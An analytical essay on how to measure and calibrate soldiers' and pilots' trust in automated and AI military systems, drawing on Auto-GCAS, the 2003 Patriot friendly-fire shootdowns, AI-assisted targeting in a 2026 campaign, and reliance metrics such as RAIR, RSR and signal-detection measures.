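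The enemy can also attack a crew's trust in a system. Decoys that set off repeated false alarms might lead the crew to switch off a system that works, which would help the enemy as much as fooling the system would. Testers could record the crew's trust before and after a red team attacks the system. The crew should lose some trust in the functions the red team fooled and keep its trust in those that held up.

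High usage may not indicate trust when personnel are ordered to use AI. According to Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, a Pentagon poster in the style of Uncle Sam reads "I want YOU to use AI", and the department's generative-AI portal, GenAI.mil, has reached 1.5 million users. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had earlier counted fewer than 50,000 AI users among 3 million personnel, as reported in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Easier access and pressure from above are likelier explanations for the increase than a thirtyfold rise in trust in so short a time, and many of the new users may have logged in only once or twice.

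Behaviour reveals more about trust when people can choose whether to use a system. TWZ describes tests in which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, put AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot turned the assistant off before it could help with the flight. That choice is better evidence of the pilot's attitude than compulsory logins would be, but it doesn't show whether the pilot thought the assistant was wrong or merely distracting.

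### Trust held by a unit

The person who decides to use a military system is often not the one who operates it or bears the risk. A brigade commander may accept a route-planning tool on the strength of a test report. A staff officer then uses it every day, and an infantry company walks the routes without seeing the screen. The company faces the most risk and knows the least about the tool. An average trust score for the brigade would mostly reflect the views of whichever group filled in the most questionnaires.

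"The unit trusts the system" can mean that the unit's members share an expectation about the system, or that their leaders have made a rule, such as letting analysts pass on a model's labels without a second opinion. A unit may keep such a rule long after its analysts have lost confidence in the labels, so a tester should report trust by role and record the unit's rules separately.

### Mutual trust between soldiers and machines

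The US Army's 2019 doctrine already defines mutual trust as shared confidence among commanders, subordinates and partners that they can be relied on and are competent at their tasks. Mutual trust is one of the seven principles of mission command, under which a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates considerable freedom in how to achieve it. The other six are competence, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

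*Toward a Theory of Human-AI Co-Learning and Trustworthiness* (Diedrich, Riccio and colleagues, 2023) argues that this kind of trust can include AI, and points out that soldiers already work with another non-human intelligence, the military dog. The paper bases its case on observable behaviour. Recruits in basic training have rated one another against short descriptions of conduct. For the value of duty, these range from "unprepared for upcoming tasks" to completing tasks efficiently. An earlier study found that such ratings were related to how much recruits trusted one another. Diedrich and colleagues would similarly list the actions that show whether an AI deserves trust in a given situation, make them measurable and train soldiers to notice them.

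In an example from Diedrich and colleagues, a reconnaissance team has parachuted in and must report by radio. An AI suggests moving 500 metres north, where the terrain would hide the signal. The team must decide whether to trust the advice, which may itself depend on an assumption about what the team will do next. They call this assumption the AI's "trust" in the humans (their quotation marks).

The first half of the argument is sound, because soldiers can rate what a machine does much as they rate what a recruit does. The second half uses "trust" too loosely. An AI's assumption about the team is a prediction, which testers can score for accuracy, but the AI has nothing to lose if the team does worse than predicted. It therefore doesn't trust anyone as Mayer and colleagues or Lee and See define trust.

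Pilots do not seem to see the relationship as equal either. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as parents to a developing machine teammate. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, and might not lose trust in it over an unethical act until they considered it mature. This would complicate measurement, because a pilot's trust score might stay level after the machine did something wrong because the pilot had expected little of it. Trust between soldiers and machines can be mutual in the sense that soldiers may have confidence in a machine's competence and the machine may predict their behaviour well, but the soldiers remain responsible.

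### Fighter pilots and the ground-collision system

Researchers have rarely followed trust in a military system from development into everyday service. The Air Force did so with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on its F-16 fighters. Auto-GCAS is conventional automation with no machine-learning model, but it takes control from the pilot when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control. It protects pilots who have become disoriented or passed out in a hard turn.

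Engineers had worked on the system since at least 1983, and pilots put up "fierce resistance" to it despite its potential to save their lives, according to the military research slides *Distrust of Automation* (2021). The Air Force introduced it to the fleet in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California, interviewed them for 20 minutes to an hour each, and looked for common themes in the transcripts. The pilots cared most that the system not interfere when they were flying low on purpose. To find out when an automatic pull-up would annoy them, developers had pilots fly towards terrain, recover at the limit of their own comfort and rate their anxiety. The developers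 could then work out how long before the last possible moment a pull-up would stop being a nuisance. The system had to act within this interval, which they called the "nuisance budget".

The test pilots also valued the system's reliability, since it was designed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash seen in the past. They liked that it pulled up the way they had been trained to, and that two arrowheads on the head-up display moved together as a pull-up approached. But Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who trusted the system too much might fly more aggressively, and that the arrowheads could help them do so by showing how close to the ground they could go.

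Researchers then followed pilots in ordinary squadrons. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three years of surveys and interviews between 2015 and 2018, covering about 500 F-16 pilots.

| Year of study | Surveys | Interviews | Pilots who had experienced an activation | Trust, in Lyons's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, "moderate at best" |
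| Second | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| Third | 77 | 103 | About 34% | "Very high and universal" |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors had caused uncertainty. Some units flew with it switched off. The turning point came in the second year, with a video of a rescue. A foreign trainee had passed out in a hard turn, and the system flew the F-16 away from the ground. Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how the trainee and his instructor later visited the test squadron. By the third year, the video had become "kind of legendary", in Lyons's words. Pilots also practised triggering a recovery themselves, so they knew how the manoeuvre felt.

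About two-thirds of the pilots in the third year had never experienced an activation. Much of their trust must have come from training, colleagues and the video. A tester who attributed trust only to each pilot's own experience would have missed how trust spread through the squadrons.

According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), being able to switch the system off helped pilots trust it. If commanders had ordered all pilots to leave it on, use would have risen, but pilots would have lost one reason to trust it.

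The rise in trust is convincing, but its cause is less clear. Rescues, training and familiarity increased together, and the researchers passed their findings to engineers who improved the system. The number of surveys fell by almost half, so a change in who answered may also have contributed. Lyons described trust in words rather than as a score, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

High trust also does not prove that the pilots trusted the system appropriately. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, judged that first-year pilots generally did, and that they kept a "healthy skepticism". They also found that the arrowheads might change how pilots flew on operations. Researchers would need to compare how low and how aggressively pilots flew before and after they came to trust the system to learn whether very high trust had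 become overtrust.

### Reliability or fit

Auto-GCAS has an unusually clear test of success, which is whether the aircraft avoids hitting the ground. Software that recommends a battle plan has no such test. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary published by the US Army War College, argues that reliability is therefore the wrong basis for trusting such software. Pfaff calls a system reliable when testers have shown that it gives accurate and repeatable results in its expected conditions. Pfaff accepts this standard for a model that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can check its identifications and retrain it. But a plan may fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the reasoning behind it.

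Pfaff cites the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it and lose the skills to take over. Decisions in a headquarters also come from staff officers, maps, data and software working together, so a test of the model alone leaves out most of what produces them.

Pfaff proposes to assess how well this arrangement fits its environment. Representational fit is whether the arrangement detects the relevant information and presents it clearly without overburdening the staff. Inferential fit is whether people and software together produce plausible explanations that suit the situation. Output and adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether the staff revise their picture when events contradict it. Commanders would reassess all three in each planning cycle and look for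 signs that the headquarters' understanding was drifting from reality.

The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on feedback. If a plan can succeed by luck, as Pfaff says, then a staff can wrongly conclude from a run of successes that its software fits. Without some independent record of accuracy, a judgement of fit may be little more than the staff's comfort with the system, which is the trust that needed justifying. Pfaff compares the staff with predators, which don't have to catch everything they chase. But when a headquarters is choosing targets, a miss may kill civilians, and the headquarters cannot treat those deaths as useful feedback.

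Reliability applies to more predictions than Pfaff allows. If a tool gives a 70 per cent chance that the enemy will cross a river tomorrow, one outcome can't show whether the figure was right. But testers can check whether about 70 of 100 such forecasts come true. Pfaff could fairly reply that a war seldom supplies 100 comparable forecasts, and that the enemy changes in the meantime. A sensible compromise would be to test the reliability of every part that testers can score, then use exercises to see whether staff notice when the software is wrong.

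### Operation Epic Fury

Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used the AI model Claude for targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. It used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform made by Palantir. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that roughly 1,000 targets were generated and prioritised this way in the first 24 hours, and puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

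A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer because many people can work at once. Fourteen reviewers on 12-hour shifts, seven at a time, could have given every target about ten minutes. If only two had been on duty at any time, they would have had less than three minutes per target. Judging how carefully anyone checked the targets therefore requires knowing how many reviewers there were and what they did, as well as the tempo.

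Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A reviewer may approve a target after careful study or because the queue is long. The published figures cover targets, strikes and users, but no survey of reviewers' trust or count of how often they rejected Maven's proposals appears to be public.

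Commanders have been more open. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the Epic Fury campaign (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). This is evidence of his own confidence in the tool, which his crews may or may not share.

The deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, added to public concern about AI targeting, but that concern does not make the strike a case of overtrust. To establish overtrust, investigators would have to determine what the software contributed, what the people who approved the strike checked, and whether they accepted something they had reason to doubt.

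### Agents and updated models

F-16 pilots had years to get used to one collision-avoidance system, but users of today's language models may have only weeks to get used to each model. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy required the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, and in May the department increased the number of suppliers cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The model behind an analyst's Maven screen can therefore change from one day to the next.

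Suppose the analyst has learned that a model misses vehicles under trees. An update fixes this, but the new model sometimes mistakes farm machinery for launchers. The analyst is still watching for the old error. A questionnaire about "Maven" would measure trust in the name, based largely on a model no longer in use. Testers need to record the model version with every answer and repeat their tests after updates. Kane and Chaudhry warn that the 30-day rule could defeat its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has worked out where it fails, and then bypass it.

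Trust may also change abruptly. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes a model by Hou and colleagues in which trust varies over time and its distance from a threshold affects how people work with a machine. If that is right, a small loss of trust after a bad update could make some operators abandon the system while the unit's average trust score barely changed.

Agents make it harder to say what a person is trusting, because the user may see only the last of many steps. If each of ten steps is right 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, the whole task is right only about 60 per cent of the time. A user who has checked a few single steps could easily expect too much of the whole task. Fighter pilots' trust in one component can also affect their trust in the whole system, according to research reported in *Study on fighter pilots and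 drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024).

How much an agent may do without approval matters as much as how well it performs. In *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, an Air & Space Forces Association panel, Colonel Timothy Helfrich wanted agents to bring the right data to the people who manage Air Force purchases. By June 2026 there was also an agent tool meant to give commanders new target options within seconds, amid concerns about the power and governance of such agents (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). An officer could reasonably let the first kind of agent work alone but insist on approving everything the second produced, so a single question about trust in agents would not distinguish between the two.

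In September 2026 the Air Force was debating how much freedom to give AI agents. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. At that month's conference, Hiatt wanted people to approve the actions of counter-drone systems at first, and eventually to start the process and then stay out of it. Barrett reported that other speakers on the panel, which included technology suppliers, argued that enemies may use fast and reckless agents with less oversight. This argument supports speed but gives no reason to think that an American agent would deserve the extra freedom.

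Air Force official Luke Cropsey has favoured a more cautious approach. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he said narrow uses let operators keep a fairly good sense of what the results should look like, so they can second-guess the model. The two approaches call for different evidence. Under Cropsey's, testers can watch whether operators catch the model's mistakes. When people are outside the process, they have few chances to catch mistakes, so testers would have to find out beforehand which actions operators would permit, under which conditions, and whether the agent's record in those conditions supports permitting them.

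## Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

A soldier's trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness for the task and conditions at hand. Overtrust is trusting a system more than it deserves, and undertrust is trusting it less than it deserves. Raising trust therefore improves calibration only for people who trust a system too little, and worsens it for everyone else.

Overtrust and undertrust can both be disastrous. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a military example of undertrust. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*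 shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and acted on their own mistaken judgement. The design of the software may also have contributed to the error.

Companies that sell a system gain from trust whether or not the system deserves it. Razin and Alexander give the example of Tesla. In early 2022, people trusted it more than any other company to develop safe self-driving vehicles, although its cars accounted for 91 per cent of crashes related to self-driving. That share partly reflects how many Teslas are on the road, so it is weak evidence of overtrust. But a company that corrected its customers' overtrust would probably lose sales, so Razin and Alexander want testers to assess trust and trustworthiness independently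 of vendors.

Trust can look right on average and still be wrong in every situation that matters, so Lee and See add resolution and specificity to calibration. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. A drone operator has poor resolution if their trust rating drops only from 6.0 to 5.8 out of 7 when jamming halves the drone's performance. Specificity is how far a person's trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system.

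### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch missiles at them. In 2003 it classified them using hand-programmed criteria rather than machine learning. During the invasion of Iraq that year, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the accident. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The system sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should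 answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

Razin and Alexander maintain that the operators in both shootdowns had the ability and time to examine the track and conclude that it was not a missile. They could then have stopped the launch, or destroyed their own missile before it reached the aircraft. Waiting might have been enough in the Tornado's case, because the British inquiry judged that the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But waiting is hard for a crew who believe a missile will hit them within a minute.

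Training also discouraged Patriot crews from questioning the system. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising generic threats, but not Iraq's particular weapons or false alarms, so they had learned to act on the system's classifications with little practice in doubting them.

The inquiry found many other causes:

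- The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace.
- Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used.
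- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The planners who set the return routes had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

In April 2003, a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a *Washington Post* article on the military investigation, archived by the AI Incident Database. Agreement among three groups is much weaker confirmation if they were all looking at the same false track.

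The Patriot's success had made it easy to trust. In 2003 it intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. That record supported trust in its ability to hit ballistic missiles, but not in its ability to tell an aircraft from an anti-radiation missile. Razin and Alexander draw on *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist with over 35 years' experience of air-defence systems. They report that before the war, testers had checked the second ability with only a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Coalition aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the testers had never tried.

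Suppose a classifier catches every real missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 20,000 friendly flights, it would raise about two false alarms. If the enemy fired one missile in that time, about two of the three alarms would be false, even though the classifier had correctly identified 99.99 per cent of the friendly flights. In 500 test flights by friendly aircraft, testers would have only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing the error.

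Nobody measured the crews' trust in the machine, so it is not known whether they trusted it too much. US Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Some of them may have had doubts and followed their training anyway. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders and not with a bias in the operator. On that view, the overtrust was in the Army's doctrine, and a questionnaire for the crew could have missed it.

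A similar mistake happened as recently as December 2024, when a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

### When to rely on a system

A simple rule captures what calibrated trust is for. People should rely on a system when the expected cost of its errors is lower than the expected cost of their own errors plus the cost of checking. If *p* is the chance that the system is wrong, *q* the chance that the person is wrong, *C* the cost of a mistake and *K* the cost of doing the work by hand, the person should rely on the system when

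*p* × *C* < *q* × *C* + *K*.

Each kind of mistake needs its own weight, based on the harm it can do. A Patriot crew can kill a friendly pilot by firing at the wrong aircraft, or die themselves by holding fire against a real missile.

Consider an AI classifier that labels vehicles as hostile or not. It is right 90 per cent of the time in clear conditions and 60 per cent in degraded ones, such as fog or smoke. The operator alone is right 75 per cent of the time in both, and 70 per cent of cases are clear. The operator's results depend on when they rely on the AI:

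| What the operator does | Cases in which they rely on the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never relies on it | 0% | 75% |
| Always relies on it | 100% | 81% |
| Relies on it only in clear conditions | 70% | 85.5% |
| Relies on it in a random 70% of cases | 70% | 79.2% |
| Relies on it in all degraded cases and four-sevenths of clear ones | 70% | 76.5% |

Always relying on the AI gives 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 per cent. Relying on it only in clear conditions replaces its 60 per cent with the operator's 75 in degraded conditions, which gives 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 75 = 85.5 per cent. Relying on it in a random 70 per cent of cases gives its average of 81 per cent in those cases and the operator's 75 in the rest, or 0.7 × 81 + 0.3 × 75 = 79.2 per cent. The last three operators in the table rely on the AI equally often, but their results differ by up to nine percentage points. A tester therefore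 cannot tell whether people's trust is calibrated by knowing only how often they rely on a system.

The time needed to check the AI's labels can change whether an operator should rely on them. In degraded conditions, the AI makes 15 more mistakes per 100 cases than the operator. If each mistake wastes an hour, labeling by hand is worthwhile only when it takes less than nine minutes a case. An overloaded operator may therefore be right to accept labels from a system that is less accurate than they are, and an observer who looked only at accuracy would wrongly call this overtrust.

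The example also depends on the operator being able to see fog. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random ones, which do not. If all of a system's errors are random, people do best by always relying on it if it is better than they are on average, and never if it is worse. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are systematic. The paper calls reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform either alone. The operator who relies on the AI only in clear conditions meets that standard, since 85.5 is higher than both 81 and 75. The one who relies on it at random does worse than the AI alone.

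### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers often report two simple figures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the system's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their answer to match the advice. Neither figure accounts for whether the advice was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found each figure in eight of them.

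Schemmer and colleagues designed a pair of measures that do. The person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Cases in which the two agreed from the start are left out, because the final answer can't show whom the person relied on. The remaining cases give two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer.
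- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose three analysts each label 100 images as showing a hostile vehicle or not. Each disagrees with the AI on 35 images, and the AI is right about 20 of these and the analyst about 15.

| Analyst | Switched when the AI was right (of 20) | Switched when the AI was wrong (of 15) | RAIR | RSR |
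|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 60% | 80% |
| B | 7 | 8 | 35% | 47% |
| C | 16 | 6 | 80% | 60% |

Analyst A's RAIR is 12 ÷ 20, or 60 per cent. The analyst kept the right answer in 12 of the other 15 cases, so the RSR is 12 ÷ 15, or 80 per cent. A and B both switched 15 times and have the same switch fraction, but A got nine more answers right with the advice than without it, and B got one fewer.

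The measures also distinguish between the operators in the vehicle example who relied on the AI equally often. If the AI's mistakes and the operator's are independent, the operator who relies on the AI only in clear conditions has a RAIR of 78 per cent and an RSR of 63 per cent, while one who relies on it at random has 70 per cent and 30 per cent. Even the better operator scores well below 100 per cent because fog is the only clue they have, so testers should not treat a perfect score as the standard.

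When an AI confirms an analyst's mistake, the analyst may stop looking. Neither ratio measures this harm, because both leave out cases of agreement. Raees and Papangelis describe an older approach, used in ten of the 22 experiments, that would count this as over-reliance, although the analyst might have made the same mistake without the AI. Asking for an analyst's answer before showing the AI's also changes the task. The Patriot crew, for example, had no chance to form their own view of the Tornado before the missile symbol appeared.

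### Discrimination and willingness

RAIR and RSR still mix how well a person tells good advice from bad with how willing they are to accept advice of any quality. Someone who accepts all advice has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero, and someone who rejects all advice has the reverse.

Signal detection theory, a method that grew out of research on radar, separates the two. It needs the rate at which a person follows good advice, *H*, and the rate at which they follow bad advice, *F*. In the analysts' table, *H* is the RAIR and *F* is 100 per cent minus the RSR. A function called *z* converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Then:

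- discrimination, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- willingness, *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A *d′* of zero means the person follows bad advice as readily as good. A positive *c* shows reluctance to accept advice and a negative *c* shows eagerness.

For Analyst A, *H* is 60 per cent and *F* is 20 per cent, so *d′* is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1, and *c* is about 0.3. For Analyst C, *H* is 80 per cent and *F* is 40 per cent, which again gives a *d′* of about 1.1, but *c* is about −0.3. A and C are equally good at telling good advice from bad, but C is more willing to accept advice. Analyst B's *d′* is about −0.5, which is worse than the 0 expected from chance.

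An instructor could use these results to decide what to teach. B needs to learn when the AI fails, while A and C may only need to know how serious each kind of mistake is. Among the disagreements, A has 11 wrong answers (eight of A's own mistakes and three adopted from the AI) and C has 10, so C does slightly better if all mistakes count equally. If adopting a false label counts twice as much as leaving one's own mistake uncorrected, A does better, with a weighted total of 14 against 16.

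### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead people to act on bad advice, as the Patriot crews may have done, or to miss a problem because no alarm sounded. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is better.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for overtrust and undertrust in 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to study a partly hidden aircraft. In most of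 these rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could then change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI or a human analyst, and described that source as having either "extensive testing and training" or testing still under way. They decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. People who got every practice round wrong switched on an AI's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Telling people that the AI was well tested mainly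 affected those whose general trust in AI was above the median.

The main weakness is that switching rates combine corrections with new mistakes, so a drop from 25 to 16 per cent could reflect better judgement or only more stubbornness. A supplementary result suggests more clearly that knowledge of AI helped participants with low scores in practice tell good advice from bad. As their background in AI increased, the share of their consequential switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

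Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Yet the two groups scored almost the same on general trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer on advice from a well-tested source as from one still in testing, while the civilians did so at nearly the same rate for both.

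Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that their training may be the reason. One reason for caution is that the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians only 52 per cent. The civilians did hardly better than guessing between two answers, so they had little to lose by following advice. The difference in trust between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but a single score from five rounds is a rough measure of skill.

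The design also favoured participants who seldom switched their answers. Because the researchers gave right and wrong advice equally often, even the "extensively tested" AI was wrong about half the time. A skilled participant would have done best to always ignore it, though participants could not have known this. The cadets' low error rate may therefore reflect confidence in their own answers as much as an ability to spot bad advice.

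The algorithm aversion figure is harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and infer that training does not eliminate aversion. They count people as following advice only if they switched answers. But if 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, there would be about 519 rounds with advice. The reported total is 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed. If so, in most of the "rejections" the cadet had nothing to change. Calculating RAIR would require knowing how often the cadets' first answers were wrong.

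The cadets are nonetheless closer to military users than most participants in this research, since 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used laypeople. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, who may have learned from older equipment when to trust a machine.

### Do explanations improve calibration?

Showing people the reasons for a system's advice has mostly not helped them judge that advice as well as many researchers had hoped.

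Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong about eight. The highlights raised RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent. RSR fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, but this drop could be due to chance. Participants rated their trust in the AI almost the same with highlights (4.40 on a seven-point scale) as without them (4.45), so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in behaviour.

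Without highlights, participants switched to good advice 29.6 per cent of the time and to bad advice 28.1 per cent. This gives a *d′* of only about 0.04, which means they could barely tell the two apart. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants avoided bad advice because they were reluctant to switch at all. With highlights, *d′* rose to about 0.2, which is still very low.

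Other experiments suggest that explanations mainly make people more willing to accept advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than those showing only which features mattered. They also lowered RSR by 1 to 25 per cent compared with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 per cent) than without (40.0 per cent). If an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their score, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

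*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) surveys this research and finds that explanations rarely lead to appropriate reliance and sometimes harm it. It argues that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer. Highlighting words in a suspected fake review does not, because a reader who can't tell whether the review is fake can't tell whether the right words are highlighted. If a model outlines a gun barrel in an image, an analyst can check whether the outlined object is a gun barrel.

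In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they were more willing to rely on the AI tended to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. The correlations were small and do not show whether willingness or use came first, but they fit Razin and Alexander's warning that most users do not examine explanations critically and that the mere appearance of transparency can reassure them. Razin and Alexander add that real transparency about a bad system should lower trust. They think operators need to know what a system is for and when it works more than they need to know how it works.

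The Patriot case supports them. An explanation that the track matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile would have been accurate and would have made the crew more certain. Telling them that the profile was generic, and that without Mode 1 codes a friendly aircraft might not answer, would have been more useful. Both facts concern the system's limits, and a crew could understand them within a minute.

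Some other methods have done better. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them give their own answer first. Both methods take time, so they suit an intelligence cell better than an air-defence crew.

### When nobody knows how far to trust a system

Trust can be calibrated only if someone knows how trustworthy the system is, and this is least known in the rare combat conditions where mistakes do the most harm. *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, states that trustworthiness may not be easy to observe or measure, and that this gets harder as systems become more complex. Testers who see no errors in 300 trials can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, which could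 still mean up to about 200 false alarms over 20,000 flights. The trials also give little evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy who has since changed tactics.

MITRE proposes giving a system only as much authority as it has shown it can handle, and relaxing the limits as evidence builds up. Aviation regulators do this with twin-engine airliners, which they allow to fly further from the nearest diversion airport as the engines prove reliable. The approach would have suited the Patriot, which could have kept classifying ballistic missiles automatically while crews needed outside confirmation before firing at anything else. But a weapon's record may come entirely from peacetime, so it may not predict performance against a real enemy as well as an airliner's record predicts performance on later flights of the same kind.

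A second reply is that the operator needs to know only whether the AI's accuracy is above or below a threshold. In the vehicle example, if checking takes no time or effort, the operator should do the work themselves in fog whenever the AI is right less than 75 per cent of the time. An estimate of 50 to 70 per cent is therefore precise enough for the operator to decide. If the estimate were 60 to 90 per cent, it would include the threshold, and the operator would have to weigh whether wrongly relying on the AI would be worse than wrongly doing the work themselves.

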